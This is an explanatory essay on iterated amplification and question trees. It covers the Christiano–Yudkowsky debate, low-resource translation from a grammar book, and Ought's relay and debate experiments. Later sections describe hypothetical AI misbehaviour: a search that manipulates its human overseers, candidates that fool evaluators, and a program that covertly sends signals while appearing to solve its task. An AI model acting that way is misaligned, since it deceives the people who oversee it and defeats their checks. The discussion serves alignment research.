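Wei Dai asked how a tree could translate at least as well as the best machine translators of the time, which were neural networks trained on pairs of sentences. The only way he knew was to have the workers simulate such a network, each doing the arithmetic of a single transistor or neuron without using anything they knew about words.

Christiano thought the workers could use what they knew by first turning the source text into a representation of its meaning and then turning that meaning into the other language. At Wei Dai's request, he sketched the first step using a sentence that Wei Dai had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. In the sentence, "some of the undisciplined children in his class" can keep still for only a few seconds.

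A worker considers every way of cutting the sentence in two. Cutting after "class", for example, gives a phrase about some children and a phrase about what they couldn't do. For each cut, other workers list the plausible meanings of each part and say what each pair of meanings would mean when combined. Further workers judge how plausible each combined meaning is. They might ask what would follow if it were true, whether the writer could have expressed it another way, or how often similar constructions occur in a large collection of texts.

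The original sentence has 20 words. If workers keep splitting phrases until only single words remain, the tree needs 3<sup>19</sup>, or about 1.16 billion, workers just for the questions about what a phrase means. But the sentence contains only 210 different stretches of consecutive words, so a tree that stores its answers needs 210 workers for these questions. This saving depends on giving a phrase the same list of meanings wherever the question comes from and letting the later comparison choose between them.

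The sketch answers the claim that workers could only imitate a neural network, because the workers in it use what they know about phrases and idioms. It doesn't show that the translation would be good. Christiano acknowledged that the workers would have to go much deeper to find the second reading that Wei Dai had in mind.

Wei Dai also saw a difficulty for distillation. Machine learning could already produce a good translator, but as far as he knew it couldn't yet produce a model that applied linguistics step by step to recreate that ability. If a tree depends on an intermediate skill that is harder to learn than the target skill, the trained model may fail to reach the target. Christiano agreed that, in general, iterated amplification works only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task directly.

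### Learning from a bad translation

People and neural networks both acquire tacit skills largely by correcting mistakes, so Wei Dai asked what happens when a customer sends back a bad translation. Training a neural network automatically adjusts the connections that contributed to the error, but the workers in a tree stay the same, and the error could have come from any of an enormous number of questions. A programmer debugging translation software can use their own feeling for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense, but workers who see only fragments can't.

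Saunders suggested working backwards from the corrected answer. At each question, a worker would look at the answers other workers had given and ask how they should have differed, then repeat this one level down. The tree would write the lesson into a database for later workers. For instance, if an agent broke a vase because the database didn't include the fact that vases are breakable, the tree would add it.

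That may work when the missing knowledge is a plain fact. Wei Dai asked what would happen if all the workers lacked a concept from linguistics, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it). Every step might then look correct to the workers who checked it. Christiano expected to add the failed translation to a store of experience and rely on the tree to use that store well.

He also accepted that some trial and error is unavoidable. Someone who can observe only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit with 20 gates must eventually guess how it works and check the guess. But he called searching for trees that simply perform well "scary business", since it brings back the normal problems of machine learning. A skill that nobody can explain probably requires such a search, and mathematical intuition later raised the same problem.

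### Skills copied from people and skills the tree must reinvent

Based on this exchange, Wei Dai distinguished between the short run and the long run for such a system. In the short run, the tree relies on skills that people already have, such as linguistics, or can improvise, such as working out what a user values. In the long run, it has to reinvent those skills from first principles and outside data. He argued that success at one stage does not guarantee success at the other. An improvised method might work too badly for people to wait for the tree to find a better one. Or the tree might do well with human skills but go wrong when it tried to replace them.

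Christiano saw no particular difference in kind between the two. He said that people also begin with informal ideas and make them more precise over time, and that the system could admit ignorance or leave a question to another process. Wei Dai replied that a system needs considerable competence to know when to do so. Christiano objected that if these were two separate risks, there would be thousands, one for every human ability that might fail to carry over, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. Wei Dai then proposed counting one risk for each general method that could substitute for human abilities, such as learning from historical data.

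The distinction helps in judging experiments even if the change is gradual. When the workers are educated adults or trained language models, most tests measure how well they combine skills they already have. A test that uses a language none of them knows comes closer to the long run, because the knowledge has to come from outside the workers.

### One grammar book

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created a test of this kind, Machine Translation from One Book. A language model must translate between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language almost absent from the web, using a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. This resembles Christiano's remedy, except that one model, rather than a tree of workers, reads the material and translates whole sentences.

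*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results for translation into Kalamang. The scores use chrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of letters, on a scale from 0 to 100. Tanzer and colleagues' model scored 45.8, and a person who learned from the same materials scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole grammar at once, later scored 59.1.

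These scores suggest that a model can use a book to do something it couldn't do before. The comparison with the person is less certain. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues pointed out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Workers who start fresh each time cannot learn this way.

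Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. They measured translation quality with chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Material given to the model | Approximate length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
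|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar example sentences for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Translation into English was no better with the whole book than with the examples alone. Translation from English scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. Scores rose as more of the test's words appeared anywhere in the material, and this accounted for the results without any separate benefit from the explanations.

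However, the examples themselves contain some grammar. Many come with a gloss, which gives the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word. In a sentence about a dog eating a fish, the gloss marks the ending that makes the word for "fish" the object. When Aycock and colleagues gave the model only the book's example sentences, glosses raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but made almost no difference in the other direction. Part of that gain may again come from vocabulary, because a gloss translates every word, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model made no use of grammatical information.

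The last row of the table is the most encouraging for a question tree. A simple matching procedure picked out example sentences that resembled the one to translate. With about 800 words of these examples, the model translated into Kalamang better than it did with the whole book, and into English almost as well. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about three minutes to read 800 words and more than six and a half hours to read the whole book. A short-lived worker could therefore use a large body of reference material if something else found the relevant passages.

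The worker would still need to see the sentence. Aycock and colleagues also tried replacing each word separately with its nearest dictionary match, which scored about 18 or 19 points in either direction. The impoverished overseer would do something similar with a dictionary, although a tree could also ask how the words fit together. The difference between this score and those in the table fits the original argument that translation depends on seeing words in context.

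Wei Dai had asked why anyone would use such workers instead of training a model directly. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, nearly the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English. On this evidence, direct training is a serious competitor to the tree, although it doesn't provide the inspectable steps that people wanted from the tree.

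### Rules, examples and the skill of using them

The result for Kalamang holds fairly well for other languages. With the same model, the whole grammar book lowered the English-to-Guarani translation score from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone left it at 25.8. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested 16 languages in *Back to School*. Adding the full grammar to a dictionary and example sentences reduced the score from 45.9 to 44.6 for Ilokano and from 47.8 to 45.4 for Minangkabau. Shaw and colleagues note that adding the grammar helped in only three cases overall.

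Example sentences might be enough only because the test sentences resemble them. Shaw and colleagues tested this on Kanuri, a language with nearly ten million speakers in Central Africa. One set of 1,000 sentences dealt with health and humanitarian aid, which the grammar book hardly covers, so the model should have needed general rules more. Example sentences still helped the most. The grammar was better than nothing but didn't work well on its own. Human judges found that the models were better at conveying meaning than at producing natural Kanuri.

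Stated rules can help if they suit the task. Aycock and colleagues replaced the book's explanations with a summary of general features of the language, such as its word order. The model was best at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when it had both this summary and the examples. It also predicted glosses best with both, but the advantage over the examples alone was only 0.7 percentage points on 97 sentences, too little to rely on.

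*Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on language about language, still calls it doubtful that current models can really understand and use a reference grammar. Other researchers have used Kalamang to study the last step of Christiano's remedy, which is storing what a system has learned. *Cartridges* (2025) uses it to test compact representations of long texts, and *SIEVE* (2026) divides the Kalamang material into word translations, single grammar rules and example sentences to train their content into a model.

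The remedy also requires workers to know how to use outside material, which a model can learn. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026), Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on several little-documented languages. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, similar sentences and usually two passages from a grammar. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a translation, and the training rewarded only the quality of the translation.

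They then tested it on five languages from unrelated families that were not used in its training. Its average chrF score was about 27, compared with 18 for the same model before training. A version trained to reproduce correct translations did better on the training languages but fell to 9 on the new ones. When Šnajdr and colleagues withheld the reference material, the first version lost its advantage. It had evidently learned a general way of using a dictionary and examples, much like the policy for using outside information that Christiano hoped a tree could learn.

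The model still made little use of the grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time. For translation into Kalamang, the score fell from 34.6 to 26.3 without the dictionary, to 27.3 without the example sentences, and only to 33.2 without the grammar passages. A larger model might make more use of the grammar. This model learned to apply dictionary entries and examples to new sentences by practising on thousands of whole sentences, without written instructions for doing so.

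## Whether workers who live for a day can invent new concepts, 2018

The model that learned to use a Kalamang grammar depended on a linguist who had already worked out how the language functions. A tree of workers has no such work to consult when it needs a concept nobody has invented. Yudkowsky (2018) named a task that requires such a concept in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, after Christiano had challenged him to find a task that such a system couldn't do.

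Yudkowsky's workers are copies of one clever person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most a day, which is long enough to understand algebra, and then stops. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky added that they are not allowed to do it merely by operating a Turing machine that runs an intelligent program. This rules out the Rule 110 approach, in which workers apply a table to symbols that mean nothing to them.

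### What Hessian-free optimization does

A neural network contains many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to make the network's errors small. The gradient is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the error rises as one parameter increases. The simplest training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It is slow when the error is steep in one direction and shallow in another.

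Suppose there are only two parameters, x and y, and the error is ½(x² + 100y²). The slopes are then x and 100y. At x = 100 and y = 1, both slopes are 100. A step that subtracts a hundredth of each slope takes y to its best value, 0, but takes x only from 100 to 99. x keeps shrinking by 1% per step, so it needs 459 steps in all to fall below 1. Subtracting more than a fiftieth of each slope would make y overshoot 0 by more at each step.

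Dividing each slope by its curvature solves this problem. The curvature is how much the slope changes when its parameter increases by 1, which is 1 for x and 100 for y. The division gives 100 and 1, and subtracting these from x and y reaches the lowest point in one step. In a real network, however, changing one parameter can alter the slope for any other, so the curvature fills a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. This table, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

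Hessian-free optimization uses the curvature without writing out the table. It needs only the change in the slopes when all the parameters move together in a chosen direction, which can be found from two gradients. In the example, moving from (100, 1) to (101, 2) changes the slopes from (100, 100) to (101, 200). The difference, (1, 100), is exactly the Hessian multiplied by the direction (1, 1). The conjugate gradient method combines a series of such measurements into a good step. It picks each new direction so that progress along it doesn't undo the progress already made.

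Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would explain this method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. A picture of a steep valley explains why curvature matters, but not how to multiply by a table that nobody has written down or which direction to measure next. Even if a good metaphor existed, he thought, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it. He admitted the example was slightly out of date because people had stopped using the method.

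### Thinking for longer

Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things". But Christiano's workers get only about a day each, and Yudkowsky understood that they might also be less able than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

Yudkowsky made the point with two Go programs. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, searches through possible continuations and learns from the results, and the rules of Go determine who has won. The other program is a hypothetical network that has no such outside check but plays somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a new network to jump straight to the state that the original reaches after 100 rounds, lets it run on from there, and repeats the process. If the original network eventually stops improving, this process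 won't produce a champion. He thought amplification had the same problem, because it can bring out only the ability that its workers would reach in the limit.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, since he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. Yudkowsky could accept that people would eventually converge on such answers and still reject the claim that they would do so if each had only a short time.

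Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far thinking can be split up. He wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and then run the experiment. Hessian-free optimization would not work as the test, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He believed he could demonstrate things that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

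In the comments, a defender of the proposal thought that people with moderate training could probably learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors", and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When asked two years later, the same person said that the demonstrations had not appeared and that progress had been much slower than hoped, even on easier physics questions.

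### Chains of easy insights

The case for expecting convergence rests on the idea that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller, easier ones. Alex Zhu illustrated this with the calculation described earlier, in which a person with an IQ of 120 has two billion years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. That is about 730 billion worker-days. A tree in which every worker asks ten questions has more workers than that by its thirteenth level, so an idealised tree would have enough workers.

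The argument behind the starting figure of 2,000 years for someone with an IQ of 180 is that people with lower IQs made most of the progress in mathematics. But those people had teachers, colleagues and whole careers to work in. Their record is mildly encouraging for a tree because it is evidence about communities that pass on what they learn, and it is only weak evidence about one person alone with arithmetic.

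The estimate depends mainly on the factor of 100 for every 20 IQ points, but the factor's size hardly matters because the argument needs only a finite number. A factor of 10 gives two million years, and a factor of 1,000 gives two trillion. Whether the number is finite, however, is in dispute. The same factor of 100 gives 200 billion years for an IQ of 100 and 20 trillion for an IQ of 80, and the same arithmetic could be continued down to chimpanzees, who in Christiano's view would never get there. The factor must therefore stop applying at some point, and we can't tell where from the calculation. A critic who thinks that a person with an IQ of 120 would simply get stuck can reject one step and has no reason to accept the total.

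The claim about chains is meant to explain why nobody gets stuck. Anyone can rewrite a finished proof as a list of short steps, which makes the claim plausible in hindsight, but the finished proof leaves out the routes that failed. If there are ten reasonable-looking moves at each of 100 steps, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, so the searcher has to recognise when a half-finished argument is promising. Mathematicians learn to do this from experience, which every new worker lacks at the start.

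The single thinker on this ladder also has to learn each result only once. Suppose instead that workers follow one another, each working for one eight-hour day and adding one idea that takes a newcomer a minute to learn. The 481st worker would spend the whole day learning the previous 480 ideas and could add nothing. The remaining 730 billion worker-days would then produce no progress.

Better explanations would raise this limit, since one general rule can replace hundreds of separate results. Pointers also help, because they let a worker learn only the part relevant to the current question. The limit still applies whenever a step requires a worker to have more in mind at once than they can learn in a day.

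### Asking how to approach the problem

A tree can use a meta-level strategy, in which some workers first decide how to approach the problem. For a hard piece of mathematics, Zhu suggested thinking of angles of attack, trying each one, and repeating the procedure for any new problem that comes up. Workers could find the angles by listing features of the problem and checking whether anybody had solved something similar. In an online discussion summarised in *Amplification Discussion Notes* (2018), Christiano proposed a similar way to generate candidate solutions, in which a worker finds an analogy to a known example and builds a new one from it.

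In a comment on Christiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver gave a fuller example. A worker who can't prove a conjecture sees that it would follow from three smaller results, or lemmas, and asks other workers to prove those. A worker given one of the lemmas does the same, and so on until someone receives a lemma they can prove directly. Workers report proofs, disproofs and failures back up the tree, and anyone who doesn't get the proofs they asked for can try a different set of lemmas. The same lemma might turn up in thousands of branches.

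This works well once somebody can state a useful lemma, but a worker who has never heard of a derivative can't ask for a proof that the derivative is zero at the top of a curve. Analogy has a milder form of the same weakness, since Yudkowsky chose his example for its lack of similarity to familiar concepts.

Part of the tree could also work on teaching. One group collects what earlier workers found, another turns it into lessons and exercises, and fresh workers try them out and report where they got lost. Nobody has to learn the subject the way its discoverers did. Yudkowsky had thought that restricting the workers to text, without illustrations, would reduce their collective ability to write textbooks that someone can read in a day.

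How much a worker can learn from a lesson depends on how long the worker has. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one critic doubted that a tree could do what a scientist does in a year without its workers becoming parts of a program they didn't understand. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each worked for a week, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The critic conceded that they probably could, since a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb the accumulated results and would have the rest of the week to add to them. But the critic thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of thought in total, could not match one scientist working for a week. Yudkowsky's workers have one day each, which is between ten minutes and a week.

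Christiano replied that a tree has to divide the knowledge as well as the work. For example, a theory might be that reality is the one thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B. One worker could be responsible for A and another for B, and neither would need to know the whole theory. He asked what people can do with knowledge in their own heads that a group could not do with knowledge divided this way.

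Another commenter answered that creative work in science and engineering often depends on a lot of information that is hard to compress. Some procedures keep everything they need in one table, so a worker can do a step and pass the table on. But a scientist working on a creative problem also remembers where they have already looked and what they thought of it. A replacement might spend a week absorbing all this and disappear before doing anything new, leaving the next replacement to start over.

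Christiano thought the tree could spread that information over many workers, but he called whether this would work an open question. He was more confident about anything people can formalise, including calculus, Yudkowsky's example in an earlier discussion. A group can easily divide formal statements among its members, and in his view intuition is only a faster way to reach what formal reasoning would reach. This is a good answer to the claim that a tree could never use calculus, but it assumes that the formal statements already exist. In Yudkowsky's challenge, the workers have to come up with them.

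### Where the rocket needs calculus

Shared memory would let the rocket designers in Zhu's example store calculus, but someone would have to work it out first. Zhu said he was still confused about the details.

Commenters on *Humans Consulting HCH* discussed how far workers could get from such a start. One of them, cousin_it, imagined a tree with ten levels in which each worker has one day and asks ten questions, and wanted to know the hardest problem it could solve. Christiano guessed that it might go from no calculus to general relativity if workers could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion workers, who together do as much work as 10,000 people working every day for 300 years. cousin_it objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like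 at each level.

For the rocket, one worker might ask how fast it will be going when the fuel runs out. Suppose it weighs 100 tonnes, half of that is fuel, and the exhaust leaves at 3,000 metres per second. Leave out gravity and air. Throwing out a small lump of fuel adds a speed of about 3,000 metres per second times the lump's share of the rocket's current mass. The worker imagines dividing the fuel into equal lumps, gives each lump to somebody else, and has the results added up:

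| Number of lumps | Estimated final speed in metres per second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 2,006 |
| 100 | 2,072 |
| 1,000 | 2,079 |

The exact answer is 2,079.4. The workers have come very close using only arithmetic, so the tree doesn't need calculus to answer this question. Without it, though, every change to the design requires another thousand small calculations. Someone might eventually ask whether these calculations have anything in common, and the workers would need the derivative to answer that.

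They could start with a simpler case and look for a definition of how steep the curve y = x² is at x = 3. One worker proposes the rise over the next whole unit, which gives 16 − 9 = 7. Another tests the proposal with half a unit and gets 6.5, and a third gets 6.1 with a tenth. The steepness shouldn't depend on who measures it, so the definition fails. A worker who has just learned algebra then tries a step of any length h and finds

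((3 + h)² − 9) / h = 6 + h.

To turn this into 6, the worker has to divide by h and then set h to zero, but dividing by zero isn't allowed. A careful worker might well report a mistake. The philosopher George Berkeley attacked calculus on this ground in 1734, and mathematicians had no fully satisfactory answer until the nineteenth century. A worker who realises that these results approach 6, and that this number is worth naming, has grasped the derivative at one point. Someone still has to see that the slopes at every point form a new curve, 2x, which has a slope of its own. The Hessian is a table of these slopes of slopes.

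Each of these steps fits into a day, but the workers have no reason to care about the number 6 before anyone has found a use for it. The rocket could give them one if a single worker saw calculations about burning fuel, draining tanks and cooling engines side by side and noticed that all of them cut a change into ever smaller pieces. A worker can notice this only if the reports describe how each calculation was done. A worker who reports only "2,079 metres per second" has answered the question well, but colleagues can't see the method from that number. To develop new concepts, workers in the tree therefore have to pass on much more than their answers require, which uses up the little reading time they have.

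Once someone has defined the derivative, the strategies described above become much more useful. Workers can prove rules, write exercises and build a course on them. They can also check an idea more easily than they can think of it. Someone who doesn't know why Hessian-free optimization works can still check the subtraction of (100, 100) from (101, 200). Christiano suggested using this difference where a person would need an insight. The tree could generate a vast number of candidates of the kind people tend to propose and have other workers evaluate them. But a search that large might also find a candidate that rates well mainly because it fools the evaluators. The evaluation can use far more workers than the search, and he considered it an open question whether that would make it secure.

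### The Chinese room and understanding held by groups

If such a search succeeded, the tree might understand a method that none of its workers understood. Philosophers have argued over a similar case since John Searle published *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in 1980. Searle imagined a person who speaks only English, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to produce replies that seem sensible to them, without understanding any Chinese. Since a computer would do nothing that the person doesn't do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

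The "systems reply" to Searle holds that the person is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The system would then be entirely inside the person, who would still not know what any of the characters meant. His opponents replied that one head might contain two systems, and that the English speaker's ignorance does not show whether the other understands Chinese.

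A real group comes closer to the question tree. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a navy crew keeps track of its ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks and report the direction of each one. Another sailor writes the directions down, and another draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The sailor who reads off a direction doesn't need to know where the ship is.

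Hutchins also observed the crew when the ship's gyrocompass failed as they were entering a harbour. The sailors then had to add several corrections to every reading by hand. After some confusion, they settled into an efficient new way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Each sailor had only adapted to what the others were doing, and Hutchins argued that the team found the solution before any of its members did.

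This is good evidence that a group can find a method that no single member invented. But the crew had advantages that the tree lacks. The same people stayed through the whole episode, heard one another, and could adjust from one reading to the next. The person at the chart also saw the result.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd distinguishes two accounts of what it means for a group to understand something in "Group understanding". On the deflationary account, a group understands when most or all of its members do. On the inflationary account, its understanding doesn't depend only on theirs. If only the tree as a whole has grasped Hessian-free optimization, Yudkowsky's workers fail by the deflationary standard. They may succeed by the inflationary one, but then none of them may be able to judge what the group is doing with its knowledge.

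### Whether the workers' intentions govern the whole

Yudkowsky accepted that the room could understand Chinese, and this worried him. If the room orders a meal, the tastes of the person inside have no influence on what it chooses. Christiano had once described to him people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

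Yudkowsky argued that an agent's good intentions apply to what the agent understands. If kind and honest people operated the parts of a Turing machine, their kindness would not make the program kind. Letting them depart from the rules whenever they saw fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the machine was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil. They would understand neither the method nor the plans it served.

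Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores highest by a standard that differs from what people want. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat.

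After this reply, a critic has to show that something in the tree is working against the workers, because their ignorance proves only that their good intentions are not enough. Nobody in the tree that added up the rocket's speed understood the whole calculation, and that tree was harmless. Yudkowsky was considering a more dangerous tree, one so large that it amounts to a clever search for whatever the workers will approve. He expected such a search to find ways of manipulating people with an IQ of 90 and a day to live. Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out harmful optimisation, and that this would put everyone "back to square one".

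One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness for claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, when even ordinary employees pursue their own aims. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal and that he had not claimed to have done it. He listed pressures that could arise in a tree of people. The workers might deliberately use powerful searches to keep up with competitors. Messages might spread because people like to pass them on, whatever their merit. Some people might start to scheme in some situations. He thought there were plausible ways to deal with each pressure, but that they still had to be worked out.

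Another commenter noted that companies are a somewhat reassuring example. They achieve things that no employee could alone, and they usually misbehave only moderately, perhaps because their executives have a fair idea of the whole without knowing the details. The worker at the top of a tree can have a similar overview only if it can understand a summary of what the other workers are doing. Such a summary can omit details, but a plan that depends on Hessian-free optimization may be impossible to summarize accurately in terms of arithmetic.

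The quality of the result doesn't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. It is easy to check that the program solves them, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as varying the computer's memory activity to send mobile phone signals. To catch such side effects, Christiano wanted the amplified system to inspect the weaker model's reasoning, as in the plan described earlier. Researchers would also need ways to find situations in which the weaker model was likely to behave badly, or to show that there were none.

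A tree that can't form the concept of Hessian-free optimization could hardly judge a design built on it. Christiano called both the inspection and the search for dangerous situations hard problems, and said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

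## Experiments with human relays and trees, 2018–2022

Experiments of the kind Christiano wanted began in 2018, when Ought gave groups of people problems that one person can solve in about an hour.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

*Solving math problems by relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020) describes a relay in which 103 programmers took part from September to November 2018. They worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received only the problem and spent ten minutes on it, making notes in a shared document and writing code. The next player continued from the notes and code for another ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer.

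The players solved only four of the 40 problems they started, but most of the chains were short. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, an average of about 70 minutes of work per problem, and found that 15 problems got fewer than five turns. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Some players could not have solved these problems alone in any amount of time, so it is hard to say how many failures came from dividing the work.

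The longest chain is more informative. Its 41 players worked for almost seven hours in total and made substantial progress, but they never fixed a mistake in one line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program within ten minutes. On another problem, the players' final answer was wrong by only one hundred-millionth.

One player later recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document with no clear next step, an example of the limit on a chain of notes described earlier. The same player made the most progress when someone had already separated out a task that required no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for the next player.

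Improving notes may take more than organising them well. In one study, described in the discussion of the relay, people passed on strategies for using a tool. Those who received their predecessor's theory of why the tool worked sometimes did worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

In late 2018, Ought also held seven one-hour online sessions with question trees. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, confirmed that its early experiments were small and used people who knew the research background.

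Ought had named textbook exercises as a hard case, but it reported no attempt at one. In all but one session, the participants tried to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each workspace, and the software divided the work among them. They solved only a few of the questions.

A question that took one person five to ten minutes took a tree at least one to two hours, so most trees ran out of time. Participants also disagreed about how to cooperate, for example whether a worker should use up a time budget or return what was left. Ought thought participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, Ought judged that the method seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

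The time limit had made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much they could read and write, for instance to 400 characters per workspace. It also introduced "oracles", people with the full background who answered the subquestions that seemed easiest to divide further. With their help, a tree could finish within an hour. But a tree that finishes this way shows only that the questions the oracles didn't answer can be divided, and somebody has to guess correctly that the oracles' questions could have been divided too.

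### Judging answers instead of finding them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having trees produce answers to having them judge experts' answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had required an extremely large tree. Judging an answer also seemed easier than producing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving it. And if an expert or a trained model can already answer a question, a tree doesn't need to reproduce that ability.

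In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review offered different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six further questions. For each one, the experts again gave competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review.

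These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the original question. Ought then let the two experts agree to explore only one branch and defer to each other on the rest.

Ought had expected good ways of dividing questions to emerge as people tried to win, but the players mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game and music reviews. Christiano and Saunders suggested a meta-level strategy in which the judge would always ask the experts which procedure to use for comparing the two answers, and then follow it. Ought found this strategy, like the others, promising but insufficient by itself, and concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time. This is discouraging for a tree that is supposed to work out its own approach, though the players had practiced only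 occasionally.

### One step of an argument at a time

Ought next dropped the search for good questions and tested only whether people could judge separate steps of a finished argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued in writing for the claim, whether or not it was true, using smaller claims and quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that counted against each step.

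Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. At least four judges rated every step. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed, so one bad step was enough to reject it. Ought collected 2,722 judgments and compared three versions of the task:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
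|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Judges given the longer arguments did better than that and accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought said its results could not show whether the longer arguments were really better than the quotations alone.

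The results also depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings. Ought chose the rules for this table after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. For the longer arguments, the best rule was roughly to accept a step only if even its most sceptical judge gave it at least a 23% chance. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to give each step more than a 50% chance, the system was wrong about 21 of 49 claims, accepting nine false ones and rejecting 12 true ones.

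The judges' mistakes show what information gets lost between the steps. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review would have learned that one was a college graduate and that the critic was mocking immature adults. The expert arguing against the claim could quote only 200 characters, and the evidence was scattered over a much longer text.

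In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. For example, the claim might be that a critic was glad a banned film's *political statement* had reached other countries, when the argument showed only that he was glad the film had reached them. He was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review mentioned it.

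True claims often failed because the evidence for them was spread across several sentences. In one review, the critic spent a paragraph describing the small humiliations of a film's main character. Anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the critic likes the film, though the critic never says so. Wei Dai had raised this kind of problem with translation. Ought hoped that larger trees would help.

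These arguments were also unusually favourable to the method. The same Ought employees made up both the claims and the arguments for them, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a short argument. Some judges of the longer arguments could read more text than the judges who saw only quotations. But Ought thought unclear instructions might explain some of the disagreement between judges, which better training might have reduced.

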